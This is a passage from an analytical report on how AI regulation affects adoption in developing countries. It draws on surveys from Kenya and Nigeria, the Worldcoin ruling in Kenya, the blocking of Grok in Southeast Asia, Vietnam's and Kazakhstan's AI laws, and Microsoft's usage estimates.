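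Still, 93% of the institutions said the central bank should issue guidance on AI. They wanted it to cover data, bias, outside suppliers and what to report when a system fails. This demand suggests real uncertainty, but the institutions were answering their own regulator, and few would want to tell it that they preferred less supervision. Agreeing that guidance would be useful also didn't commit them to anything. By November 2025 the central bank was finalising a guidance note, according to Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI*.

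Some lenders did not wait for the guidance. The lenders' most common use of AI was assessing credit risk, at 65%, and 46% developed applications in-house. Missing rules should delay such projects, but the lenders may have thought a ban unlikely or feared losing customers to rivals. Under the theory, either would be a reason to start early.

Electricity matters more in Nigerian hospitals and clinics. *Prepared Or Unprepared?*, a study of Nigerian health workers, *Prepared Or Unprepared?* (2026), lists ten possible barriers to AI and the share of 761 respondents who chose each:

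| Barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of training and education | 84.7% |
| Poor infrastructure, including power | 71.1% |
| High cost | 61.0% |
| Fear of losing jobs | 60.6% |
| Ethical concerns, including liability | 52.9% |
| Data privacy and security | 52.7% |
| Lack of institutional support | 48.2% |
| Unreliable internet | 45.6% |
| No clear regulatory framework | 41.3% |
| Resistance to change among staff | 38.0% |

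The missing framework ranked ninth, although two in five respondents chose it. This ranking may understate the problem, because a doctor who worries about liability for an AI system's mistake is also worrying about an unclear rule. Health workers also rarely decide what a hospital buys. They notice power cuts and a lack of training every day, while managers and lawyers may be more aware of regulatory risk.

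Some companies in the Philippines worry about having too many rules. In a survey from Amazon Web Services and the research firm Strand Partners, reported by BusinessWorld, about 42% of businesses feared that AI rules could slow innovation and adoption, and 40% feared higher compliance costs. Lack of skilled people was the biggest barrier to wider use of AI, and 48% called access to capital critical for growth. Amazon sells AI and cloud computing and would benefit from lighter regulation, so independent evidence would be more convincing.

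Smaller or less detailed surveys also rank cost among the top barriers. In Zoho's Kenyan survey, 43.2% of companies cited financial limits and 40.9% cited untrained staff (Irungu, 2025, *Kenya leads Africa in data privacy as AI adoption accelerates*). *Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026) found that subscription cost was the most common barrier to using AI tools at work, with government restrictions last. But only three of its 36 respondents were born and working in the Global South, so it provides almost no evidence about poorer countries.

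### Whether people know the rules that exist

A policy can reduce uncertainty only if decision-makers know about it. Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, asked people in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy. Of 156 respondents, 69% were unsure, 17% said no and 14% said yes.

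By the OECD's dates, every one of these countries except Namibia had a strategy by the end of 2025. About 84% of the respondents came from those four countries, so most of them did not know about a document that their government had adopted or was about to adopt. The respondents are not typical of the public or of business, because the researchers recruited them through university networks, 57.8% were in Ghana, and the largest age group was 18 to 24. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute paid for the study.

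If people at universities have not heard of a strategy, many small firms probably haven't either, though a bank's lawyers may have. A strategy cannot encourage a firm to invest by making the rules clearer if the firm has never heard of it, but it might still help in other ways, such as by paying for training.

Large companies can also adopt rules from abroad. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, in *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), examined 2,972 companies and found that 43.7% publicly described an AI strategy but only 13% said they followed a formal governance framework. Just over half of that 13% cited the EU's AI law, and nearly half of those citing it operated outside the EU. A company that sells in Europe may have to meet EU requirements anyway, and using the same system elsewhere can then be cheaper than waiting for each government to write its own law.

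This makes missing national rules less important for a multinational than for a local lender with no European customers. But it applies to few companies, since only about 7% of the whole sample cite the EU law. The sample also favours large companies. About 60% are from developed markets, and few are from Africa.

The data come mostly from public documents, which a language model searched for evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the results, and companies could correct their entries. If a company had not published something, the researchers recorded the information as insufficient, so the figures measure what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. Thomson Reuters writes in its own summary that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the report found only that they do not report conducting any.

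### How well the answers fit the theory

The prediction about cheap tools fits the surveys best. Many organisations use AI without internal policies or detailed national rules, and they could stop much of that use at little cost. The permission view predicts the same pattern, so the surveys do not help to choose between the two explanations.

The evidence that missing rules delay costly AI projects is mixed. Kenyan lenders cite compliance as an obstacle almost as often as skills and cost, and nearly all want guidance. Yet many already use AI to assess borrowers, and those without AI mostly cite a lack of money and skills. According to the World Bank, gaps in adoption between countries are wider for more complex kinds of AI, which is consistent with uncertainty delaying expensive projects. But complex systems also need more money, better data and more skilled staff, which would produce the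 same gaps even if every country had clear rules.

"Regulation" is also too broad a survey answer to test the theory. One firm may choose it because data protection law is expensive to follow, another because it fears a strict AI law, and a third because it does not know what the law will be. Only the third is waiting for information. Clearer rules would help that firm, while the first might want cheaper compliance and the second might want no new law.

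A better survey would ask each firm what its largest postponed AI project was, how much of the cost it could recover and what news it was waiting for. Kenya's central bank could go further by comparing lenders' AI spending before and after its guidance takes effect. If uncertainty had been holding lenders back, spending on expensive systems should rise more than spending on subscriptions. Comparing the lenders with Kenyan insurers, which answer to a different regulator, would help separate the effect of the guidance from that of cheaper and better AI.

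## What courts and regulators do with and without an AI law

Court files and regulators' orders record what officials told a company, when, and under which statute. They are more specific than questionnaires, where a firm can tick "regulation" without naming the rule that worries it. Two episodes, one over iris scans in Kenya and one over a chatbot in Southeast Asia, took place in countries that had no AI law at the time.

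### Worldcoin in Kenya

Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project that gives people tokens if they let a device called the Orb scan their irises. The scan is meant to prove that each account belongs to a different person. An American company, Tools for Humanity, runs the project with a German affiliate, and a local firm, Platinum De Plus, signed people up in Kenya. Collection there began in May 2021. Within a week of the public launch in mid-2023, more than 350,000 Kenyans had registered, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*. Each received tokens worth about KSh 7,000 ($50). The consent form also covered the use of iris images to train AI models.

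Kenya has had a Data Protection Act since 2019 and has a Data Protection Commissioner to enforce it. The High Court of Kenya's 2025 decision in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* describes the Commissioner's office's dealings with the company, based mostly on the office's sworn account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The office discovers the data collection |
| 19 April 2022 | It asks the American company for its legal basis |
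| 23 June 2022 | It tells the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it shows a lawful basis |
| 14 September 2022 | The company's lawyers write that processing will go ahead |
| 15 September 2022 | The office registers the German company as a data controller |
| 18 April 2023 | It registers the American company too |
| 30 May 2023 | It orders both to stop collecting iris and face data |
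| 2 August 2023 | The government suspends Worldcoin |
| 5 September 2023 | The office cancels both registrations |
| 5 May 2025 | The High Court rules that the collection was unlawful |

In the same month as the suspension, a Nairobi court also ordered the companies to stop processing new biometric data until it had heard the Commissioner's complaint, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). The 2025 judgment came from a different case, which took 20 months. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, had started that case with four other organisations on 25 August 2023.

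The judge found that the companies had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, a written risk study that the Act requires before high-risk processing. She held that the consent was invalid because the tokens induced people to give it and one signature covered several purposes. She also found no evidence that the companies had met the conditions for sending the data abroad. She gave them seven days to erase the data under the Commissioner's supervision and barred them from collecting more without an adequate assessment or in return for tokens. They could therefore resume collection if they did so lawfully. The Katiba Institute has since welcomed the deletion of the data.

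The companies had argued that the petitioners should have complained to the Commissioner first. The court disagreed, because under the Act only people whose own data are at stake can lodge such a complaint. It also dismissed an objection that the foreign companies had not been properly served, since their agents and lawyers in Kenya had taken part in the case for months. The court could therefore apply existing law to a foreign technology company, though this would be harder with one that offers a chatbot over the internet and has nobody in the country.

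Before it scanned anyone, Tools for Humanity could have known that Kenyan law required a lawful basis for collecting biometric data. By June 2022 it had been told in a letter that its basis was unclear. It could not have known when the regulator would act, and the regulator made this harder to guess by issuing it a registration certificate the day after it announced that it would carry on. The company might reasonably have thought that the objection was not very serious.

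Officials had also not issued the guidelines on the commercial use of personal data that the Act provides for, and the court declined to order them to. The communications regulator told the court that it had been unaware of Worldcoin and that cryptocurrency was outside its remit. An AI law might have settled which body was in charge. It would probably not have made the company's duties much clearer, because the main one, to assess the risks first, was already law.

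### Grok in Southeast Asia

In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women and children and share them on the social network X. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within six days of one another, all under laws that were not about AI.

Indonesia was the first to suspend Grok, on 10 January. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation for private online services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. Article 9 of that regulation requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain or spread prohibited content. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the ministry's first findings were that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesians.

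Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January under a 1998 statute. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images. The regulator answered that this did not address risks from Grok's design, according to Bernama, the national news agency, and blocked it on 11 January. The Philippines announced its own ban on Grok on 15 January and treated the "undressing" of people in photos as a cybercrime, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

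Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January, after X added safeguards and met officials, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*. Indonesia restored access on 1 February in return for a written commitment from X. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", APSN (2026) reported.

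xAI had good reason to expect something like this, at least in Indonesia. In July 2022 the ministry had used the same regulation to block eight sites, including PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam, because they had not registered, according to a court brief by the International Commission of Jurists (2023). The Constitutional Court of Indonesia had also explained in public how the blocking power and the regulation fit together. Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*, described government action as likely inevitable, though that is easier to write after the event.

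Still, the 2022 blocks were about missing paperwork, so companies couldn't tell from them how much filtering an image generator would need. X seems to have thought that a reporting system was enough, and it learned otherwise in Malaysia only when the block came.

| | Worldcoin, Kenya | Grok, Indonesia | Grok, Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Data Protection Act 2019 and the constitutional right to privacy | Ministerial regulation of 2020 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 |
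| Time taken | 15 months from first letter to suspension, 21 more to judgment | Blocked for 22 days | 8 days from first notice to block, then 12 days blocked |
| Outcome | Data erased, conditions on any return | Access restored under supervision | Access restored under monitoring |
| Known beforehand | The duties, and from 2022 the regulator's objections | The ban on such content and the power to block | The same, plus two notices |
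| Not known | Whether and when anyone would enforce the duties | Which safeguards would be enough | Which safeguards would be enough |

The Grok cases moved quickly partly because they were easy. Anyone with a phone could see the harm, hardly anybody defended it, and the ministry could cut off access with one order. In Kenya, officials had to read contracts and consent forms. A credit model that wrongly refuses women loans is harder still to police, because no customer can see the evidence. The Grok and Kenyan cases also made international news. Less visible harms leave no such record, so these cases probably make existing law look more effective than it usually is.

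### The AI laws of Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have each passed a general AI law. The details below come from the translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The accountancy firm EY (2025) is the source for Kazakhstan's regulator and the law's start date there.

| | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
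|---|---|---|
| Date of the law | 10 December 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Start date | 1 March 2026 | 18 January 2026 |
| Time for systems already in use | Until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance | No general grace period |
| Regulator | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development |
| Who sets the risk level | The provider, which notifies the ministry if it is medium or high | The owner or holder |
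| Main duties | For high-risk systems: an assessment before launch, checks on data quality, logs, human oversight | Risk management with a yearly update, documentation, user support |
| Labels | On AI-made sound, images and video | On synthetic content, in a form people can see and machines can read |

Kazakhstan bans seven kinds of AI system, including those that manipulate people into harmful decisions and, with some exceptions, those that detect emotions without consent. Vietnam's law is unusual in requiring an organisation that uses a high-risk system to compensate anyone the system harms, even if everyone followed the rules. The organisation can then try to recover the money from the supplier.

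When Vietnam's AI law took effect, firms had neither detailed guidance nor a final list of high-risk systems. A decree with the first detailed guidance followed on 1 May, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The prime minister issued the list on 30 June, after a consultation that had opened in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Firms therefore had at most a draft list for the law's first four months.

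Vietnam's final list of high-risk AI systems took effect on 15 August and has 46 entries, 31 of them in transport (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, 2026). One of the two banking entries covers systems that score borrowers and decide on loans without independent approval by a credit officer. This resembles the case of the market trader whose bank refuses her by text message. Her bank could keep its model out of the high-risk class by having an officer independently approve each decision. If the model did count as high-risk, the bank would have to publish a general description of how it works, but it would not have to tell her why it refused her.

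Her position would also be unclear in Kazakhstan, but for different reasons. The law lets users ask for an explanation of results that affect their rights, but "in the manner prescribed by the user agreement", which the system's owner normally writes. It also defines a user as someone who uses the system for a task, which fits the loan officer better than the applicant.

Two Kazakh lawyers, Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), also point out in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* that the law doesn't define a developer, distributor or integrator, so it is hard to tell which company in a chain is liable. They think proving that a particular programmer or owner was at fault is nearly impossible under the current civil code. An analysis published by Chambers found inconsistencies between the AI law, the data protection law and a new Digital Code. The fines are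 also small. A large company that leaves out the machine-readable marks, for example, pays 432,500 tenge (under $1,000), according to The Qazaqstan Monitor, although repeated breaches can lead to its system being suspended or banned completely.

Even so, Khamidullina and Greshnikov believe that written rules make the legal environment more predictable, and that investors often look for predictability before entering a market. They advise businesses on compliance, so they have some interest in firms taking the law seriously.

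Other governments are at earlier stages. Uzbekistan's Senate has approved a bill with labelling duties, fines and up to 15 days of arrest, according to Orda.kz's *Uzbekistan to Impose Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*. Yilma and Mutung'u wrote in allAfrica that in June 2026 the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills were before their parliaments, while Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were still considering legislation.

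### Offices that exist only on paper

*Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) compares four developing countries with the European Union and finds that the promised institutions mostly do not exist. Chowdhury and Das are former Bangladeshi civil servants at the University of Melbourne.

- **Indonesia.** Its 2020 strategy called for an AI ethics council, which the government has never formed.
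- **Ghana.** The government launched its strategy in October 2023, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026. The Responsible AI Office it promised does not exist.
- **Rwanda.** By 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million for its policy, under 2% of the estimated cost. Its Responsible AI Office has not opened.
- **Bangladesh.** The new policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. One of them, the data governance authority, will probably start with about a dozen officials on loan from the technology ministry, few of whom know machine learning.

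The European Union is also behind. Only eight of its 27 member states had formally named their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline.

Chowdhury and Das also cite the AGILE Index, which puts middle-income countries more than 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in the ability to implement regulation. This gap is a difference between groups in one index, and it doesn't measure how often any regulator enforces a rule.

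Despite the article's title, the documents it discusses in the four countries are strategies and policies, not laws. They are evidence that governments fail to build the offices they promise, but it is only a reasonable guess that the same would happen under a statute. Indonesia also complicates the argument, because it had no ethics council in January 2026 and still blocked Grok. Its communications ministry already had a regulation, the power to block and the staff to use it.

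Staff shortages matter most for duties that involve reading technical files. Suppose a regulator has 12 officials who each spend 220 days a year reviewing these files, and each file takes one official ten days. Together they can review 264 systems a year. If firms notify the regulator of 1,000 systems, it can review each one about once every four years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times between reviews.

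### Copying the European Union's AI Act

Vietnam's lawmakers took many concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, and the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills use the Act's risk categories. Borrowing appeals to ministries with few lawyers because the EU took three years to produce its text, and anyone can reuse the definitions for free. International companies can also reuse some of the documents they have already prepared for Europe.

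Copying the EU's AI law may improve access to the European market less than supporters hope. The EU's rules apply to whatever a company sells in the EU, so a Kenyan firm would have to meet them whether or not Kenya had a similar law. A copy could save the firm from running two compliance systems. An agreement to accept each other's safety assessments would help more. Vietnam's law encourages this kind of cooperation, but the EU would first have to trust the Vietnamese assessors.

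Similar wording can also mislead. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) found many discrepancies between the Vietnamese and European laws, and vague points that the Vietnamese government still had to clarify. The EU Act, for example, treats nearly all credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, whether or not a loan officer is involved. A misunderstanding of this sort arose in Kenya over Worldcoin, when Tools for Humanity claimed several legal bases for the same processing. The Kenyan regulator had to write to the company's lawyers about where Kenya's rules departed from European guidance, and explained that each activity can have only one legal basis in Kenya.

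Writing in allAfrica, Yilma and Mutung'u object more broadly that European laws suit mature digital markets with well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. African governments borrowed their first data protection and cybercrime laws from Europe with little regard for local conditions, which may be why enforcement has been so poor. They want governments to first find out how companies and public bodies are using AI, who controls the data and who is harmed.

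The Worldcoin judgment counts partly against the case for avoiding European law. Kenya's consent rules closely follow the European ones, and the Commissioner cited a decision of the EU's top court to support her case. The borrowed law did protect Kenyans, but only after five private organisations went to court. And a government that avoids copying European law doesn't necessarily write its own rules. According to Chowdhury and Das, a Google report guided Nigeria's AI strategy and recommended that the country adopt cloud services first, and Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development.

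Whether a country should copy another's AI rules is easier to settle one duty at a time. An official can check whether a video is labelled by looking at it, and whether a banned "undressing" tool still works by trying it, so a government can copy rules like these with little difficulty. Checking whether a company has governed its training data properly takes specialists and access to the system, and a government with neither couldn't enforce that duty if it copied it.

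### Stronger existing law

The OECD recommends that governments treat AI as a technology that cuts across sectors, with regulators learning to oversee it within their present mandates. A central bank, for instance, would issue guidance on credit models, and a health ministry would oversee diagnostic software. The OECD also wants regulators to state what level of risk is acceptable, so that they do not block useful systems out of excessive caution. It recommends that they test new products with firms in supervised sandboxes. Senegal has planned a sandbox but not yet opened it.

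An advantage of this approach is that the regulators already exist and some already act. Its weakness is that a product may not fit clearly within the remit of any one regulator, as happened among three regulators with Worldcoin, which was part currency, part identity system and part AI training project. The approach also can't impose duties missing from current statutes, such as testing a credit model for bias, unless a regulator has the power to add them.

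Chowdhury and Das would start instead with one well-funded regulator and two or three sectors. In a country with a handful of machine learning specialists, that may be the better use of them. The two proposals can be combined if the specialists work as one team and the bank, health and data regulators call on that team when they need a system tested.

### Whether an unenforced law makes firms more certain

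A firm can learn from an AI law what its duties are and which office is in charge. A Vietnamese bank in December 2026 knows more about both than it did a year earlier, because it has a statute, a decree, a list and a deadline. Most of that knowledge came from the implementing texts. If the government had passed only the statute, the bank would have known little more than that some systems would be high-risk.

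When a law isn't enforced, firms that comply pay for assessments that their rivals skip. Those rivals save money but cannot be sure the law will stay unenforced, since a scandal, a new minister or a lawsuit could prompt enforcement. Worldcoin operated in Kenya for more than two years under a law that nobody enforced against it, and then had to stop at once. Without a statute, it would at least have had no unenforced duties to worry about.

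Chowdhury and Das warn that a framework without a working regulator gives investors a false impression of stability, but Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect investors to value clear rules. Both can be right about different investors. A multinational or a licensed bank tends to follow written rules whether or not anyone checks, so even an unenforced law narrows its choice of what to build. Such a law does little for a small lender, which mainly wants to know what happens to firms that ignore it. Nobody has yet compared firms' expectations or spending before and after one of these laws, which are less than a year old.

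On the present evidence, an unenforced AI law gives most firms no more legal certainty than existing law does, and can give them less if its main terms are undefined. A record of decisions gives them more guidance. Khamidullina and Greshnikov note that Kazakhstan's courts have yet to develop a practice on AI, but that they have decided enough personal data cases for companies to know that they are often held liable.

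## How far AI adoption depends on policy: usage and procurement data

If strategies and laws change how people, firms and governments behave, the change should eventually appear in data on what they use and buy. A policy could affect how much AI a country uses, which kinds, and on what terms (who owns the data, who sets the price and who is responsible for mistakes). International statistics mainly measure how much AI is used, and they cover only chatbots and similar tools.

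### How Microsoft estimates AI use

The most widely quoted figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share in early 2026 at 17.8% worldwide, 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. In the table below, the 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

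| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening. It widened in percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed because use grew by about a quarter in both groups over the year. The same growth rate added fewer points in the South, which started from a lower level.

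Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft produces the estimates:

1. They start with Windows users who share diagnostic data and work out what percentage visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity of any kind in a month.
2. They multiply the result by a factor for how many people in the country have a computer or tablet.
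3. They estimate use on phones by multiplying again by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic.
4. They add the computer and phone shares together and subtract an estimate of the people who use both.

If 30% of a country's Microsoft users visit an AI tool and the computer factor is 0.2, then 6% of the population uses AI on computers. If mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, 9% use AI on phones. The overlap is 6% of 9%, or about 0.5%, so the estimate is 14.5%. Microsoft observed only the 30%. With a traffic ratio of 2 instead of 1.5, the estimate from the same logs would be 17.3%.

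These adjustments matter most in poor countries, where few people own a computer. Misra and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 for the computer factor because estimates for countries with very few computers would otherwise be unrealistically low. The results for the poorest countries therefore depend partly on a number the researchers chose. They also replace a country's mobile ratio with the regional average if the ratio is more than 1.8 times that average, which lowers the estimate for countries where nearly everyone goes online by phone.

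### What the estimates miss

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) counts someone who opened a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it every day. The estimates also leave out AI features inside other software, such as office programs (Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026)). Several people who share a phone or an internet café computer may all use a chatbot, but the method has no step that counts people per device.

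The 19 tools also exclude systems such as a bank's credit model or a hospital's X-ray software. If organizations put off adopting AI because rules are missing, they should put off costly systems like these the most. Microsoft's data therefore measure a kind of AI use that national policy is relatively unlikely to affect.

Microsoft has too little data to make separate estimates for 36 of the 147 economies, 29 of them in sub-Saharan Africa, so it uses regional averages instead. Ghana, Nigeria, Togo, Mali and eight other West African countries all have the same regional average of 9.3% for late 2025. A researcher who compared Ghana, which has a strategy, with Togo, which was still developing one, would therefore find no difference. Mauritius, the first African country with a strategy, has no figure because Microsoft did not make separate estimates for countries with fewer than two million people.

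The poorest countries have the least data. Of the 20 countries in the researchers' table with GDP per person below $1,100, only The Gambia, Lesotho and Rwanda have their own estimates.

This makes it hard to check the claim in UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* that use remains close to 5% in many low-income countries. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 are mostly a little higher. The lowest is 5.1%, for Cambodia, a lower-middle-income country. Rwanda is at 6.3%, and the regional averages for sub-Saharan Africa run from 6.8% to 9.7%.

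Microsoft's figures put the gap between the Global North and Rwanda at about 4 to 1, but other data suggest a far wider one. High-income countries have an estimated 50 times as many ChatGPT users as low-income countries, according to World Bank data in UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend*. They have only about twice as many people, so the gap per person would be roughly 25 to 1. People in poor countries may rely more on other chatbots, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It may not be possible to estimate the share of people using AI in the poorest countries more precisely than between 1% and 10%.

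### Countries of similar income, with and without a strategy

The table below pairs African countries with similar incomes, each of which has its own usage estimate. According to the OECD's April 2026 list, the first country in each pair had an AI strategy by the end of 2024 and the second has none. GDP per person and the share of people online come from Misra and colleagues' data, and the usage figures are Microsoft's for the second half of 2025.

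| Country | Strategy | GDP per person | People online | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 2022 | $1,010 | 35% | 6.3% |
| The Gambia | None listed | $888 | 47% | 10.9% |
| Egypt | By 2022 | $3,457 | 73% | 13.4% |
| Morocco | None listed | $3,771 | 91% | 10.9% |
| Tunisia | 2022 | $3,978 | 73% | 12.7% |
| Namibia | None listed | $4,168 | 66% | 13.8% |
| Algeria | 2024 | $5,364 | 77% | 12.0% |
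| South Africa | None listed | $6,023 | 77% | 21.1% |

The country without a strategy has higher AI use in three of the four pairs, and the average difference is about three percentage points in its favour. South Africa accounts for most of that difference. Its usage rose to 23.1% in early 2026, the highest of any African country measured (Davison, 2026, *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind*). The government withdrew its draft AI policy a few weeks later.

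Adding Senegal and Zambia to the countries with a strategy, and Botswana and Gabon to those without, makes two groups of six. Average AI use is 11.6% in the first group and 14.0% in the second. But the countries without a strategy are also nearly twice as rich on average, with a GDP of about $5,100 per person against $2,800, so the gap does not show that strategies reduce AI use. A worldwide comparison would probably show higher use in countries with a strategy, because rich countries are more likely to have one and also use more AI. Income alone could produce the difference in both comparisons.

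The groups are also very small, and usage varies widely within each. A strategy would have to raise usage by roughly four percentage points, or about a third of the present level, for this comparison to reliably distinguish its effect from chance. The comparison could not reliably detect a smaller but still useful effect, such as an increase of one percentage point.

AI use also varies widely among countries with strategies. Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand all adopted theirs between 2020 and 2022. In late 2025, use was 12.7% in Indonesia, 23.5% in Vietnam and 10.7% in Thailand, the richest of the three. Having a strategy can't explain why Vietnam's figure was more than twice Thailand's. The content of the strategies might be part of the explanation, as might language, schooling or the popularity of particular apps.

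### Income, access and language

Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between countries' GDP per person and their AI use. People in richer countries can more easily afford devices and data, and their governments have more staff to write AI strategies. A study that ignores income will therefore overstate the effect of strategies on AI use.

Internet access, electricity and skills could mislead a study in the same way. Microsoft compares the two halves of the world at each stage that someone has to pass before using AI:

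| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use of generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

For every 100 people with basic digital skills, about 39 in the North and 32 in the South use AI. If basic digital skills were as common in the South as in the North, and 32% of people with those skills still used AI, total use there would rise from 15.4% to about 22%, closing more than half of the gap with the North. The calculation is rough, because people who have just learned to use the internet might take up AI more slowly than those who learned years ago.

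Misra and colleagues make a similar argument about internet access. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates, only 9% of working-age people used AI. Among people with internet access, the figure was 23%, compared with 20% in the other economies. In Zambia, 12% of working-age people used AI, but 34% of those with internet access did. The researchers conclude that the main barrier is access, not a lack of demand.

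The conclusion is plausible for countries like Zambia, though people who are already online in a poor country tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than those who are not. The researchers warn that newly connected users may differ from early ones. The figures for AI use among people online are also meaningless when they are based on a regional average. In Uganda, 66% of internet users apparently use AI, more than in Singapore, but that figure is an East African average divided by Uganda's small number of internet users.

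Internet access explains the gaps in AI use within some of the pairs above better than others. Rwanda has fewer people online than The Gambia, and counting only internet users narrows the gap in AI use between them. But South Africa and Algeria have the same share of people online, so South Africa's much higher AI use must have another cause, possibly its widespread use of English.

Language seems to affect AI adoption. Countries where most people speak a language with little online text, such as Malawi and Laos, use less AI even after adjusting for income and internet access, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Laos is the stronger evidence because it has its own estimate, while Malawi's figure is an average shared with Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique. UNDP says AI effectively supports fewer than 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A government can pay for local-language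 data under an AI strategy, or through its universities or culture ministry without one.

### The price of a phone

Most of these obstacles change slowly, but the supply of cheap phones is expected to fall quickly. On 2 December 2026, the market research firm IDC forecast that manufacturers would ship about 180 million smartphones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million.

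IDC expects a shortage of memory chips to reduce total phone shipments by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, and to raise the average price to $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). These figures imply that phones under $200 made up about 42% of shipments in 2025 and will make up 19% in 2027.

That doesn't mean 353 million people will lose the chance to own a phone, because existing phones will keep working and some buyers will turn to second-hand ones. Part of the fall also comes from how the category is defined. A $180 phone that goes up by 15% to $207 leaves the category, even if just as many people buy it. But a $27 increase is serious for a family living on $100 a month, and people who were about to buy their first smartphone may put it off.

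Rising phone prices could easily distort a study of AI policy. If a government adopted a strategy in January 2027 and AI use then stopped growing, a before-and-after comparison would make the strategy look ineffective, when the cause might be higher phone prices. A comparison with richer countries would have the same flaw, because people there can more easily afford the increase.

Governments can also influence phone prices. Where import duties and sales taxes add a lot to the price of a phone, cutting them might do more for AI use than a national AI strategy. An inventory of AI policies would not include such a tax cut.

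### Use before and after a policy

A before-and-after comparison avoids some of these problems, because a country's language and income change little in six months. Microsoft's most detailed example is South Korea, which is rich but shows the difficulty well. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second half and 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft gives three reasons for the 2025 rise.

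- **Policy.** Between July and November 2025, the government set up a national AI strategy committee across ministries and announced plans for AI education.
- **Better models.** On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.
- **A craze.** In April 2025, pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, made with ChatGPT, spread across Korean social media and brought in millions of new users.

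Two of the three factors, the better models and the craze, had nothing to do with the Korean government, and the craze came months before the committee. Microsoft does not estimate how much each factor contributed. The models and the craze are more likely causes of such a fast rise, because new committees and school plans usually take years to affect what people do, while people can use a better free chatbot the day it is released.

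Microsoft also credits policy for the United Arab Emirates' lead in AI use, which reached 70.1% of working-age people in early 2026. The government appointed a minister for AI and launched a strategy in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and used AI in public services. Microsoft argues that this made people familiar with AI and more willing to trust it. Early policy may well have helped, but the country is also rich and has almost complete internet access, and its government spent money on AI services, which most governments with a strategy have not done. Microsoft also sells AI to governments, so it stands to gain if they believe that government adoption leads to public adoption.

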